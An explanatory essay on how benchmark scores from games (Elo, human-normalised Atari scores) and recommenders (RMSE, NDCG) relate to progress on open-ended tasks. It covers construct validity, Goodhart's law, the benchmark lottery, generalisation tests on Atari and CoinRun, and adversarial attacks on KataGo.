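# How well benchmark scores in games and recommendation track progress on open-ended tasks

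## What do these scores measure, and what is an open-ended task?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. Two long-running families of benchmarks come from games and recommendation. In a game benchmark, a program plays chess, Go or an old Atari title, and researchers count its points or wins. In a recommendation benchmark, a program predicts which films, products or posts a person will choose, and researchers check the predictions against the person's actual choices. Software can compute either kind of score, so people don't have to argue over the result. Much of the work people want from AI, such as carrying out a research project or designing a house, has no fixed scoring rule, so people may treat a rise in the existing scores as progress in general. Whether the scores can be used this way depends first on what they measure.

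*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as test data plus a metric, which a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The metric is the rule that turns performance into a single number. In a game benchmark, the game replaces the test data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, adds the phenomenon people want to know about and the claim they make from the results. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric counts exact matches with the answer key. The task and metric together form a proxy, a quantity that researchers measure in place of the phenomenon itself.

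### How games are scored

The simplest game metric is the raw score, the points a game awards, but scales differ between games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which offered Atari 2600 games as a shared test for learning programs, tried dividing each program's score by the score of a player pressing buttons at random. In Freeway, where random play earns almost nothing, ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became ratios in the thousands. In Asteroids, no learning program's ratio was above 1, meaning none beat random play.

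Researchers now mostly use the human-normalised score, which has two reference points:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the program's average score, and the other two terms are the averages of random play and of a human player. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints the usual reference averages for Breakout, which are 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for a professional human tester. A program that averages 100 points therefore gets (100 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 3.4, often written as 340%. A result of 0 means equal to random play, 1 means human level, and a negative number means worse than random.

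According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), "human level" usually refers to the scores of professional game testers, which papers reuse as constants. The highest possible score relative to that level varies from game to game. Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so a flawless program gets (21 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 1.18, while Breakout leaves room for many times the human score. A few games like Breakout can therefore account for most of a plain average over dozens of games. For its overall figure, *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) uses the interquartile mean, which limits the effect of such games by discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

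Many games between opponents produce only wins, losses and draws. The win rate is the share of games that a player wins, usually with a draw worth half. It depends heavily on the opposition, since a program that beats beginners nine times out of ten may lose every game to masters. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for tournament chess, corrects for this. It gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If A and B are the ratings, then:

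expected score of the first player = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. In the traditional version, a rating changes after every game by K × (result − expected score), where K is a constant such as 32. With K = 32, beating an equally rated player earns 16 points, and beating someone rated 400 points lower earns about 3. AI researchers often fit all the ratings at once instead, as *The Token Games* (2026) does for language models that set puzzles for one another.

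The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would not change its predictions. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), a test of language models on ten board games, centres the ratings on 1500 within each group of contestants. A 1600 in one group therefore cannot be compared with a 1600 in another, and if every contestant improved equally, no rating would change. An Elo rating summarises who beat whom and, as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes, carries no information about the task.

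### How recommenders are scored

A recommender is a program that picks items for a person from a large catalogue. Netflix (2006) offered a million dollars for a better one and asked contestants to predict withheld star ratings, from 1 to 5. The metric was the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true ratings. If a program predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars for films that a customer rated 5, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, their squares average 5/3, and the RMSE is about 1.29. Lower is better, and squaring makes one error of two stars count more than two errors of one star. Netflix's own system had an RMSE of 0.9525, so it typically missed by a little under one star, and the prize required 0.8572.

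A blog post in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, questioned whether this was the right target. Predicting 3½ stars for a film that someone would rate 4½ counts as the same error as predicting 2½ for a middling film they would rate 3½, but only the first error makes the program overlook a film they would love. People mostly want a few good suggestions, so it hardly matters how well a program predicts their ratings of films they would dislike.

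Metrics for ranked lists address this. Recall at k is the share of a user's withheld choices that appear among the first k recommendations. NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also gives credit for placing them near the top. With the formulas in *Correct and Weight* (2026), a correct item at position i earns 1 / log₂(i + 1), and the total is then divided by the highest total possible for that user. Take a user who watched three films, B, D and F, which the researchers removed from the data before training. The recommender returns this list:

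| Position | Film | Watched? | Value of the position | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | B | yes | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 3 | C | no | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | D | yes | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| 5 | E | no | 0.387 | 0 |

Two of the three watched films are on the list, so recall at 5 is 2/3, or 0.67. The list scores 0.631 + 0.431 = 1.062. A perfect list would have the three watched films in the top three places and score 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. NDCG at 5 is therefore 1.062 / 2.131, or about 0.50. Moving B and D up to the first two places would raise NDCG to 0.77 and leave recall unchanged. In many experiments, researchers withhold only one item per user, and then, as *TME-PSR* (2026) notes, recall is 1 if that item is on the list and 0 otherwise.

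These definitions are not fully settled. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2022), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, found software libraries that calculate metrics with the same name differently and so return different results from the same input. In 47% of the cases they examined, the metric's definition was unclear or missing.

A deeper problem is that the "no" beside film A may mean the user dislikes the film or has never come across it. Offline accuracy measures how well a recommender predicts logged choices that researchers withheld from it. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) explains that relying on this measure assumes that past behaviour is a fair proxy for preference and that predicting it well goes with recommending well. The alternatives are user studies, where volunteers judge the recommendations, and online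 tests, where a live service shows different recommenders to randomly chosen users. Both are expensive, and more than 70% of published studies use offline evaluation.

### What the scores are supposed to show

Social scientists use the word "construct" for a quantity, such as intelligence, that can't be measured directly the way height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn's puzzle games, where LinkedIn tells players that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. The solving times may be accurate, but speed at sudoku is poor evidence of who is smarter.

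One way to check what a benchmark measures is to compare its scores with those of other tests. They should agree with tests meant to measure the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks. They found, for instance, that the accuracy score of a well-known test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like other tests of bias did. They also caution that few if any AI benchmarks have established validity, so a new test may agree with an old one that was itself wrong. Agreement can also come from a shared format, such as multiple choice.

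Researchers have used game scores and recommendation scores as evidence of quite different things. They have often treated game scores as signs of general ability. The Atari platform of 2012 carried the subtitle "An Evaluation Platform for General Agents", and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) had already argued that the properties that make games good tests of narrow AI also make them good tests of general intelligence. *AI GameStore* (2026) goes further and proposes testing AI on all the games that people could invent and enjoy, and comparing it with a typical human player given the same amount of practice. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced a public arena where language models play one another, called games a "robust signal" of general problem-solving intelligence.

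Recommendation accuracy has mostly been used to support a more modest claim, that the system can identify what people want. Netflix's contest rules defined its recommender's job as predicting whether someone would enjoy a movie, and *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) describes the purpose in much the same terms. Even this claim is open to doubt, because correctly predicting a click doesn't show that the person was glad to have clicked. With chess, the doubts start only when someone infers an ability outside the game from a program's wins.

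### What makes a task open-ended

An open-ended task has a loosely specified goal, good solutions that nobody can list in advance, and results that need judgement. Some researchers also use "open-endedness" in a formal sense, for systems that keep producing novelty. The contrast with well-structured problems goes back at least to *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. In a well-structured problem, Simon wrote, a mechanical process can test any proposed solution against a definite criterion, the solver can represent the possible states, moves and relevant knowledge in advance, and the computation is feasible. An architect who sets out to design an original house has almost none of this. There is no definite test of a good design at the start, and the materials Simon lists as conceivable range from wood and Vermont marble to ice and camel's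 hides.

In the same year, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described "wicked" problems in social policy. According to the criteria listed by FoAM, an arts and research network, such problems have no definitive formulation, and their solutions are better or worse rather than true or false.

Simon thought the boundary was a matter of degree, and he found even chess hard to classify. A best move exists in principle, but no real player can calculate it, so players rely on rough evaluations and keep redefining the problem as the game goes on. Still, the rules determine the result of a finished game, which is enough for a benchmark.

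Predicting someone's next click is just as easy to mark, because the log contains the item they clicked. But the purpose of the prediction, helping a person find something worth their time, is open-ended, and the log doesn't record whether that happened. A research project is open-ended from the start. The question may change halfway through, two teams may both do excellent work with nothing in common, and specialists may need years to agree on what the work was worth. Parts of a project can still be well structured. For example, a mechanical checker can test a proof in formal logic, as Simon noted, but it can't assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

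### Three senses of "tracking" progress

The claim that a benchmark score tracks progress on open-ended tasks can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

*Tracking across systems* means that systems with better scores are also better at the other task. Researchers test this by ranking a set of systems on both and computing a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they have no consistent relation. Desai and colleagues compared 53 models in this way. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) reports that models that did better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. The correlation also depends on which systems are in the sample. In August 2025 Google acknowledged that a specialised chess engine such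 as Stockfish, which cannot write a sentence, would beat every leading language model at chess. Chess ratings might therefore track wider ability among language models but fail to do so once chess engines are included.

*Tracking over time* means that gains in the score go with gains in the other task. For example, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) cites the higher chess Elo ratings of Google's Gemini 3 models over the previous generation as a sign of rapid progress. A score can track a task across systems without tracking it over time. Suppose four models rank in the same order on a benchmark and at office work. A year later, their successors all score 20 points higher on the benchmark but do the office work no better. The orders still match, but the 20-point gain reflects no improvement at office work. The Oxford researchers behind the LinkedIn example make a similar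 complaint, that benchmark scores keep improving while real applications lag behind. A score can also seem to track a task over time when the two are unrelated, because any two quantities that rise over the same years will look connected on a chart.

*Tracking under optimisation* means that the link holds even when developers try to raise the score. This is the hardest of the three to satisfy, because a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it (Goodhart's law). Suppose that among language models not specially trained for chess, the better players are also the better planners. A developer who then adds millions of chess games to the training data may raise a model's rating by hundreds of points without improving its planning elsewhere, so the earlier correlation may no longer hold. Similarly, a team that tunes a recommender for clicks may find that sensational headlines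 raise the click rate fastest, whether or not readers like the articles.

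## How does a fixed metric shape what gets built?

A developer who trains a model on millions of chess games to raise its rating changes one model, but when a research community competes on the same score, the score also influences which methods people study, publish and fund.

### The common task method

Much of AI research follows a pattern that DARPA, the US military's research agency, introduced in the 1980s for machine translation and speech recognition. In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, the linguist Mark Liberman describes it as a "common task", in which researchers share training data, agree on a formal metric and compare their approaches in an open competition.

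Fixed metrics were a response to distrust of research on machine translation and speech recognition. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician Donoho recounts how John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed machine translation research in the 1960s and concluded that people were admiring theories of language instead of checking how well anything translated. According to Donoho, Pierce's criticism ended nearly all US work on machine translation for decades. Liberman's slides for *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) quote an equally harsh verdict on speech recognition research, that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment". Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne of DARPA with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. They think no other kind of programme could have been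 funded in the US at the time.

Donoho says a common task needs a public training dataset, a set of competitors, and a referee who runs each entry on hidden test data and reports its accuracy automatically. The Netflix contest had this form. Because the referee scores every entry on the same test, different groups can compare their results, and a newcomer can show an improvement without first persuading anyone of a theory.

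The comparison then becomes a condition for publishing. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) note in *The Benchmark Lottery* that reviewers often complain that a method was not tested on a particular dataset or does not beat the best score on it, so researchers choose the datasets that reviewers expect. Prizes and grants also favour gains that outsiders can see. Over time, people shift their work towards what the score can measure. If a translation benchmark marks one sentence at a time, for example, a team can publish a paper for getting 1% more sentences right but gets no credit for keeping the tone consistent through a whole novel.

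Established methods also gain an advantage as researchers learn tricks for raising their scores on a benchmark. Competitors on GLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, found that training a model on one of its datasets first improved results on others, and this became standard practice. A new kind of model that can't use such tricks starts at a disadvantage. Dehghani and colleagues add that seven of the eight GLUE tests involve comparing pieces of text, which suits the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They argue that researchers might have put more effort into other designs if GLUE had used different but equally reasonable tests.

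### Chess and the fast fruit flies

When the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time to play chess in 1965, he called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is cheap and reproduces quickly. The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, points out that the fly also influenced genetics. Research on how traits pass between generations flourished, while embryology, for which the fly was less convenient, was neglected.

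Chess already had a notation, a library of recorded games, tournaments and numerical ratings. A chess programmer could therefore show progress every year, which researchers working on language or reasoning couldn't do. This was especially valuable in the 1970s, when a critical British report led to cuts in AI funding. From 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion.

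In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways to build such a program. Both look ahead through possible moves and replies, score each resulting position, and work backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself (the minimax algorithm). Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can leave White either 3 points ahead or 2 points behind. After the second, Black can leave White either 1 point ahead or level. Black would pick the worse result for White each time, so the first move is worth −2 and the second 0, and White should play the second.

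Shannon's "Type A" chess programs examined every move to a limited depth, while his "Type B" programs picked out a few promising moves, as people do, and looked further along those. Shannon preferred Type B and expected Type A to be slow and weak. But Type A programs were easy to write and hard to break, and they played better as computers got faster, while early Type B programs sometimes discarded good moves. Ensmenger writes that developers almost completely abandoned Type B after a Type A program won the main American computer chess championships in the early 1970s. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, examined 200 million positions per second using 480 custom chips.

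John McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, a book review that appeared a few weeks later, complained that the focus on winning had come at a scientific cost. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, compared it to geneticists breeding flies to race: "we would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He named three abilities that harder problems require and that tournament programs did without:

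- selecting which moves deserve attention;
- recognising that a move resembles one that has already failed in a similar position;
- dividing a position into parts and analysing them separately.

To illustrate the last of these, he imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide. People would play almost as well as before, but programs like Deep Blue would have too many moves to search deeply. He proposed strictly limiting computing power in the contest, perhaps to one second per move on a standard machine, so that programmers would need better ideas to win.

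Nobody can check McCarthy's claim that the field would have learned much more by keeping the older methods. He also conceded in a footnote that Deep Blue discarded some moves deep in its search. But Ensmenger reaches a similar conclusion, that computer chess produced few theoretical insights, and blames programmers' approach to the game more than the game itself. Kasparov later argued that chess still had a role as a "laboratory of cognition", citing AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself.

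### Averages over 57 Atari games

With Atari, the choice of average was enough to change which program looked best. Researchers commonly test on 57 games and combine the human-normalised scores into one number. They can use the mean or the median, which is the middle score when the games are in order from worst to best. A third option is the capped mean, which counts any score above 100% as 100% and any score below 0 as 0 before averaging. Here are two imaginary agents on five games:

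| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 3,000% | 400% |
| Game 2 | 300% | 250% |
| Game 3 | 150% | 200% |
| Game 4 | 0% | 120% |
| Game 5 | 0% | 110% |
| **Mean** | 690% | 216% |
| **Median** | 150% | 200% |
| **Capped mean** | 60% | 100% |

Agent A beats Agent B on the mean but loses on the median. Each average would also give Agent A's developers a different incentive. Doubling A's score on game 1 would raise the mean to 1,290% and leave the median and capped mean unchanged. Raising its score on game 3 to 250% would put A ahead of B on the median. Bringing games 4 and 5 up to human level would raise the capped mean from 60% to 100%, but the median would stay at 150% and the mean would rise only to 730%.

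Montezuma's Revenge was one of the real games in the same position as games 4 and 5. A player explores a maze of rooms, and a learning program may need hundreds of actions to earn its first points. If most of the 57 scores are far above 100%, going from 0 to human level on this game doesn't affect the median. It adds 100/57, or about 1.75 percentage points, to a mean that may be in the thousands. The capped mean rises by the same amount, but its maximum is 100%, and scores above human level on other games can't make up for the missing points.

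Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first learning program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. They compared it with MuZero, a program that plans ahead using a model it has learned, and with Never Give Up, Agent57's predecessor:

| | MuZero | Never Give Up | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 3,422% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,360% | 1,933% |
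| Capped mean | 89.9% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Games above human benchmark | 51 | 51 | 57 |

MuZero led on the mean and the median but had the lowest capped mean. Its score of 27,469% on one game, Beam Rider, added 482 percentage points to its mean. MuZero and Never Give Up each passed the human benchmark on 51 games. Their capped means imply that MuZero averaged about 4% of human level on the remaining six, and Never Give Up about 53%.

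Agent57 gave itself extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learned 32 ways of playing, which differed in how much they explored and how much weight they gave to distant rewards, and a controller chose among them for each game. It needed 5 billion frames of play to pass the human benchmark on 51 games and 78 billion to pass it on the last, Skiing. Playing that many frames at the console's normal speed would take about 40 years. Skiing gives its reward only at the end of a run, so the program has to connect the result with a gate it missed much earlier. A perfect run is worth only 108% of the human score, so all that extra play could add at most 1.9 points to the 57-game mean.

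Exploring without immediate reward and learning from delayed results are useful well beyond Atari, so the capped mean arguably encouraged more valuable research than another thousand percent on Beam Rider would have. Once a program reached a capped mean of 100%, however, its score could not rise further. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) focused on how quickly a program could learn. After 200 million frames, its program MEME scored twice as much on Asteroids as Agent57 had after 90 billion, though only a sixth as much on Alien.

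### Which tasks become standard

Researchers have to choose tasks before they can average the scores, and they tend to choose the same ones. *DataFinder* (2023), which built a search tool for datasets, looked at which public datasets papers used. In every field it covered, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car.

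A dataset can become standard for reasons unrelated to its original purpose. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) gives the example of diabetes records from the Pima, a Native American people. Researchers have used these records thousands of times as a practice problem for classification programs, but the community's participation in research did not significantly reduce its diabetes or obesity.

Dehghani and colleagues call the result a "benchmark lottery", since a method may seem superior partly because it suits the tasks that happen to be standard. To test this, they took 55 models' scores on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE, and re-ranked the models on different selections of tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and nearly 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed about the top three. Many of the models were variants of the same design, so small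 differences could decide the order. A model with a large lead would be much less vulnerable to the choice of tasks.

The problem also affects newer benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that random selections of tasks preserved the rankings fairly well on average. But in the worst case, on the scientific programming benchmark SciCode, the rank correlation was −0.19, so the selection tended slightly to reverse the order. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty raised the worst-case correlation to 0.56.

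### Recommendation research settles on old ratings

A live test of a recommender requires a service with users, whereas anyone can download a file of ratings and calculate NDCG. The most popular source of ratings is MovieLens, a series of datasets from a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota. *Real-World Recommender Systems for Academia* (2017) reports that people downloaded MovieLens 140,000 times in 2014. That year, the paper's team released data from Docear, a program for organising research literature, including 308,146 recommendations made to users. Over the next two and a half years, 31 researchers requested the data, and the team knew of none who had published an analysis.

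Even research that began as a criticism of accuracy mostly relies on offline tests. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) reviews 53 papers on making a list reflect the mix of a person's interests. For example, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get about 70% romances. One motive for this work is that accurate lists can be boring, which seems like something to ask users about. Of the papers reviewed, 88% evaluated their methods offline, 8% ran user studies and one ran an online test. The survey notes that others have found a similar pattern elsewhere in recommendation research.

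All the offline papers measured accuracy, and researchers usually expect to lose some of it when they improve the mix of recommendations. In the only online test, however, the adjusted recommender promoted less popular items without reducing the share of recommendations that people clicked. If that result is typical, researchers who work only offline may be rejecting useful methods because of a drop in accuracy that users don't notice.

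MovieLens also did not make results comparable, as a true common task would. Dehghani and colleagues found no standard way to divide the data or score the results. Some papers hold out random choices for testing, and others hold out the most recent ones. Some report NDCG and others recall, and in one case the same methods swapped ranks when the metric changed. Researchers can therefore pick a set-up that favours their method, perhaps without realising it, which Dehghani and colleagues call "rigging the lottery".

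### The case for shared metrics

Most critics of benchmarks don't want to abandon them. Dehghani and colleagues credit shared benchmarks with major breakthroughs, and Donoho argues that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that used common tasks systematically. His examples include machine translation, fingerprint recognition and voice recognition on phones. He also cites Liberman's observation that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off, mostly through many small improvements. At 10% a year, an error rate of 20% would fall to about 7% in a decade.

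Shared tests also expose weak ideas. Pierce complained that an impressive theory could attract money without producing better translations, and a hidden test makes this much harder. But comparisons have to include the best existing methods. Dehghani and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that search engine research stagnated for a decade because researchers compared their methods with weak alternatives.

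Donoho's argument has a selection problem, because organisers set up common tasks where they can check the answers. Success on those tasks is weak evidence about work whose answers can't be checked that way. The argument is most convincing when the score is close to what people want. Someone who dictates a letter wants fewer wrong words, so a lower error rate is useful to them. But Simon and his colleague Allen Newell wanted a chess program that made good moves for the right reasons, which can't be judged from who won a tournament.

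## Did mastering single games show general ability?

Between 2013 and 2019, programs that learned from experience surpassed strong human players in one game after another. Many people saw these wins as steps towards general intelligence, partly because the programs had learned much of their play themselves, whereas Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge from its programmers. Researchers can test that view by changing a game slightly, or by giving the program a different task, and measuring how much of its ability remains.

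### From Atari to StarCraft

The Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program from the London company DeepMind, learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by rewards. For each action available on the current screen, its neural network estimates how many points will follow. After acting, the program adjusts the estimate roughly like this:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate on the next screen − old estimate)

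α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ is slightly below 1 so that points earned later count for less. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the action earns 1 point, and the highest estimate for the next screen is 12. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (1 + 11.88 − 10), or about 10.29.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reported the best results to date on six of seven games, using the same network design and settings for all seven. A 2015 version learned 49 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. This was good evidence that the learning method was general, at least across Atari games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played Pong had no training on Breakout. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*,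 also got competitive scores from much simpler programs that added up weighted features of the screen. They chose features that captured assumptions built into DeepMind's network, so part of that network's success probably came from a design that happened to suit Atari.

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), DeepMind's own history of its games research, reports that many experts had thought this was a decade away. Commentators at first took one of AlphaGo's moves for a mistake, and Go experts later explored new strategies because of it. People could reasonably infer that a program can find ideas in Go that humans had missed, but they could infer little about other games, because AlphaGo couldn't even play checkers without retraining, as the survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017)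 notes.

Its successor AlphaZero used a single algorithm to master chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, which was better evidence of general ability. But people still had to design the network's inputs and outputs for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) therefore describes it as less general than "general game playing" programs, which generate these parts automatically from a written description of the rules.

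Two later programs played video games in which a player sees only part of the map and must act in real time. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a battle game for two teams of five, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league in the strategy game StarCraft II. These results suggested that reinforcement learning could handle long games with hidden information, which are more like practical problems than chess is. The conditions were still narrow. OpenAI Five, for example, played with only 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 characters.

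Moufarek and Bolton conclude that this work showed AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training", but add that the real world doesn't come with scores and rule books. *Playing With AI* (2026), a test of language models on the text adventure Zork, cites what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the "first-step fallacy". This is the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any progress in the first counts as progress towards the second.

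### Small changes to Atari games

In Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, then a leading reinforcement learning program, on the standard version and tested it on changed layouts without further training. A3C averaged 0.6 points per game when the paddle was a few pixels higher, and 9.6 when there was an extra wall in the middle of the screen. The researchers' own program, which learned rules of cause and effect between objects, averaged 41.4 and 35.2 on the same layouts.

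One weakness of this comparison is that the researchers didn't report A3C's score on the standard game, so we can't tell how far it fell. A3C also had only 200,000 frames of practice, which is very little for Atari, and may have played badly for that reason. Lack of practice is a less likely explanation for the result of another of their experiments, in which A3C trained until it stopped improving. During training, hitting bricks of six colours earned a point and hitting bricks of two other colours lost one, with the colours in random positions. For the test, they put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. A3C showed no preference for the good side, which suggests that it had never learned that colour determined the reward.

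Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used variants that the games' original designers had included to entertain people, which rules out the suspicion that researchers chose changes to make the program fail. They trained DQN on the standard version of four games for 50 million frames and tested it on the variants. Because a variant may simply be harder than the standard game, they also trained DQN on each variant from scratch for the same number of frames.

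| Variant | DQN trained on the standard game | DQN trained on the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, with cars that change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Space Invaders, with moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders, with hidden aliens | 179.0 | 518.0 |
| Breakout, with hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken up the screen across a busy road, and going up while avoiding cars works in every variant. DQN evidently learned something more specific. When trained on the standard game and tested on a variant with buses and faster, heavier traffic, it averaged 0.2 points, while a program that only walked up averaged 5.0.

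Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent on the variants after every 500,000 frames of training. Early on, practice on the standard game also raised its scores in the faster traffic. Later, the agent adapted so closely to the standard game that those scores fell. The standard score tracked a broader skill only early in training, and nobody looking at that score alone would have noticed the change.

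Some of what DQN learned was still useful as a starting point. The researchers retrained it on the standard game with two techniques that discourage memorising, then trained it for another 50 million frames on the variant with faster traffic. It reached 25.4 points, while a network trained from scratch on that variant reached 4.8 after 50 million frames and 7.5 after 100 million.

### New levels of the same game

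Atari games have only a few variants each. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game that generates as many levels as an experimenter wants. A character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin at the far right, and it dies if it hits an obstacle. They trained eight agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and a ninth on a practically unlimited supply, all for the same number of steps. They then tested the agents on levels that none of them had seen. The difference between an agent's scores on training levels and new levels measured how far it had overfitted, that is, adapted to its particular levels instead of learning the game.

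Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and even those trained on 16,000 did noticeably worse on new levels than on their training levels. The ninth agent, which trained on about two million levels, did best on new ones. Larger networks and some randomness in the agent's actions also helped. In Procgen, a later collection of 16 games with generated levels, OpenAI researchers found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on those they had trained on.

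The CoinRun results suggest that much of the problem came from the benchmarks. When an agent is tested on the same screens it trained on, as was usual with Atari, it can score as well by memorising as by understanding, and developers have no reason to use techniques that prevent memorising. More varied training can fix this within one game. But CoinRun's test levels came from the same generator as its training levels, and a new game is a much bigger change. The 2020 survey *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* still described transferring skills between games as an unsolved problem.

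### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

A program with an excellent record can have large gaps in its ability, even in the game it was trained on. KataGo, a Go program built on AlphaZero's approach, is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. The second program is otherwise weak enough that human amateurs can beat it.

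KataGo's strength depends on its number of "visits", roughly how many positions it examines before each move. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Under the Elo formula, the second result would put the attacker about 620 points ahead of KataGo. But a single rating for each player can't represent these results, because amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else, including those amateurs. KataGo earned its high rating against opponents who were trying to play good Go, few of whom would ever have produced the kind of position the attacker creates.

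KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training data. Against a version from May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo didn't search, and none of 400 when it used 600 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it beat that version too. In February 2024 the developer added more examples. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another attacker, which aims for a bigger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the resulting version even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

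The defences made the attack harder, cutting its win rate from 97% to 56% even with a new attacker. But a person who had lost a few games this way would probably recognise an oblong ring as the same trick, while KataGo seems to have learned only the particular rings in its training.

### Transfer of skill and transfer of method

These tests all measure a trained agent's skill. The methods developed to train agents on games have been much more useful outside games than the agents themselves.

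AlphaZero combines reinforcement learning with self-play and search. For each position, a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search uses these suggestions to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays against itself this way and trains the network to imitate the search and predict the results of the games, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

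In 2022 DeepMind applied a version of this, AlphaTensor, to matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. AlphaTensor treated the search for a faster procedure as a single-player game in which each move adds one multiplication, so fewer moves give a faster procedure. For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, it reduced the number of multiplications from 49 to 47. AlphaProof, from 2024, treats mathematical proof similarly, proposing steps that a mechanical checker confirms. It solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

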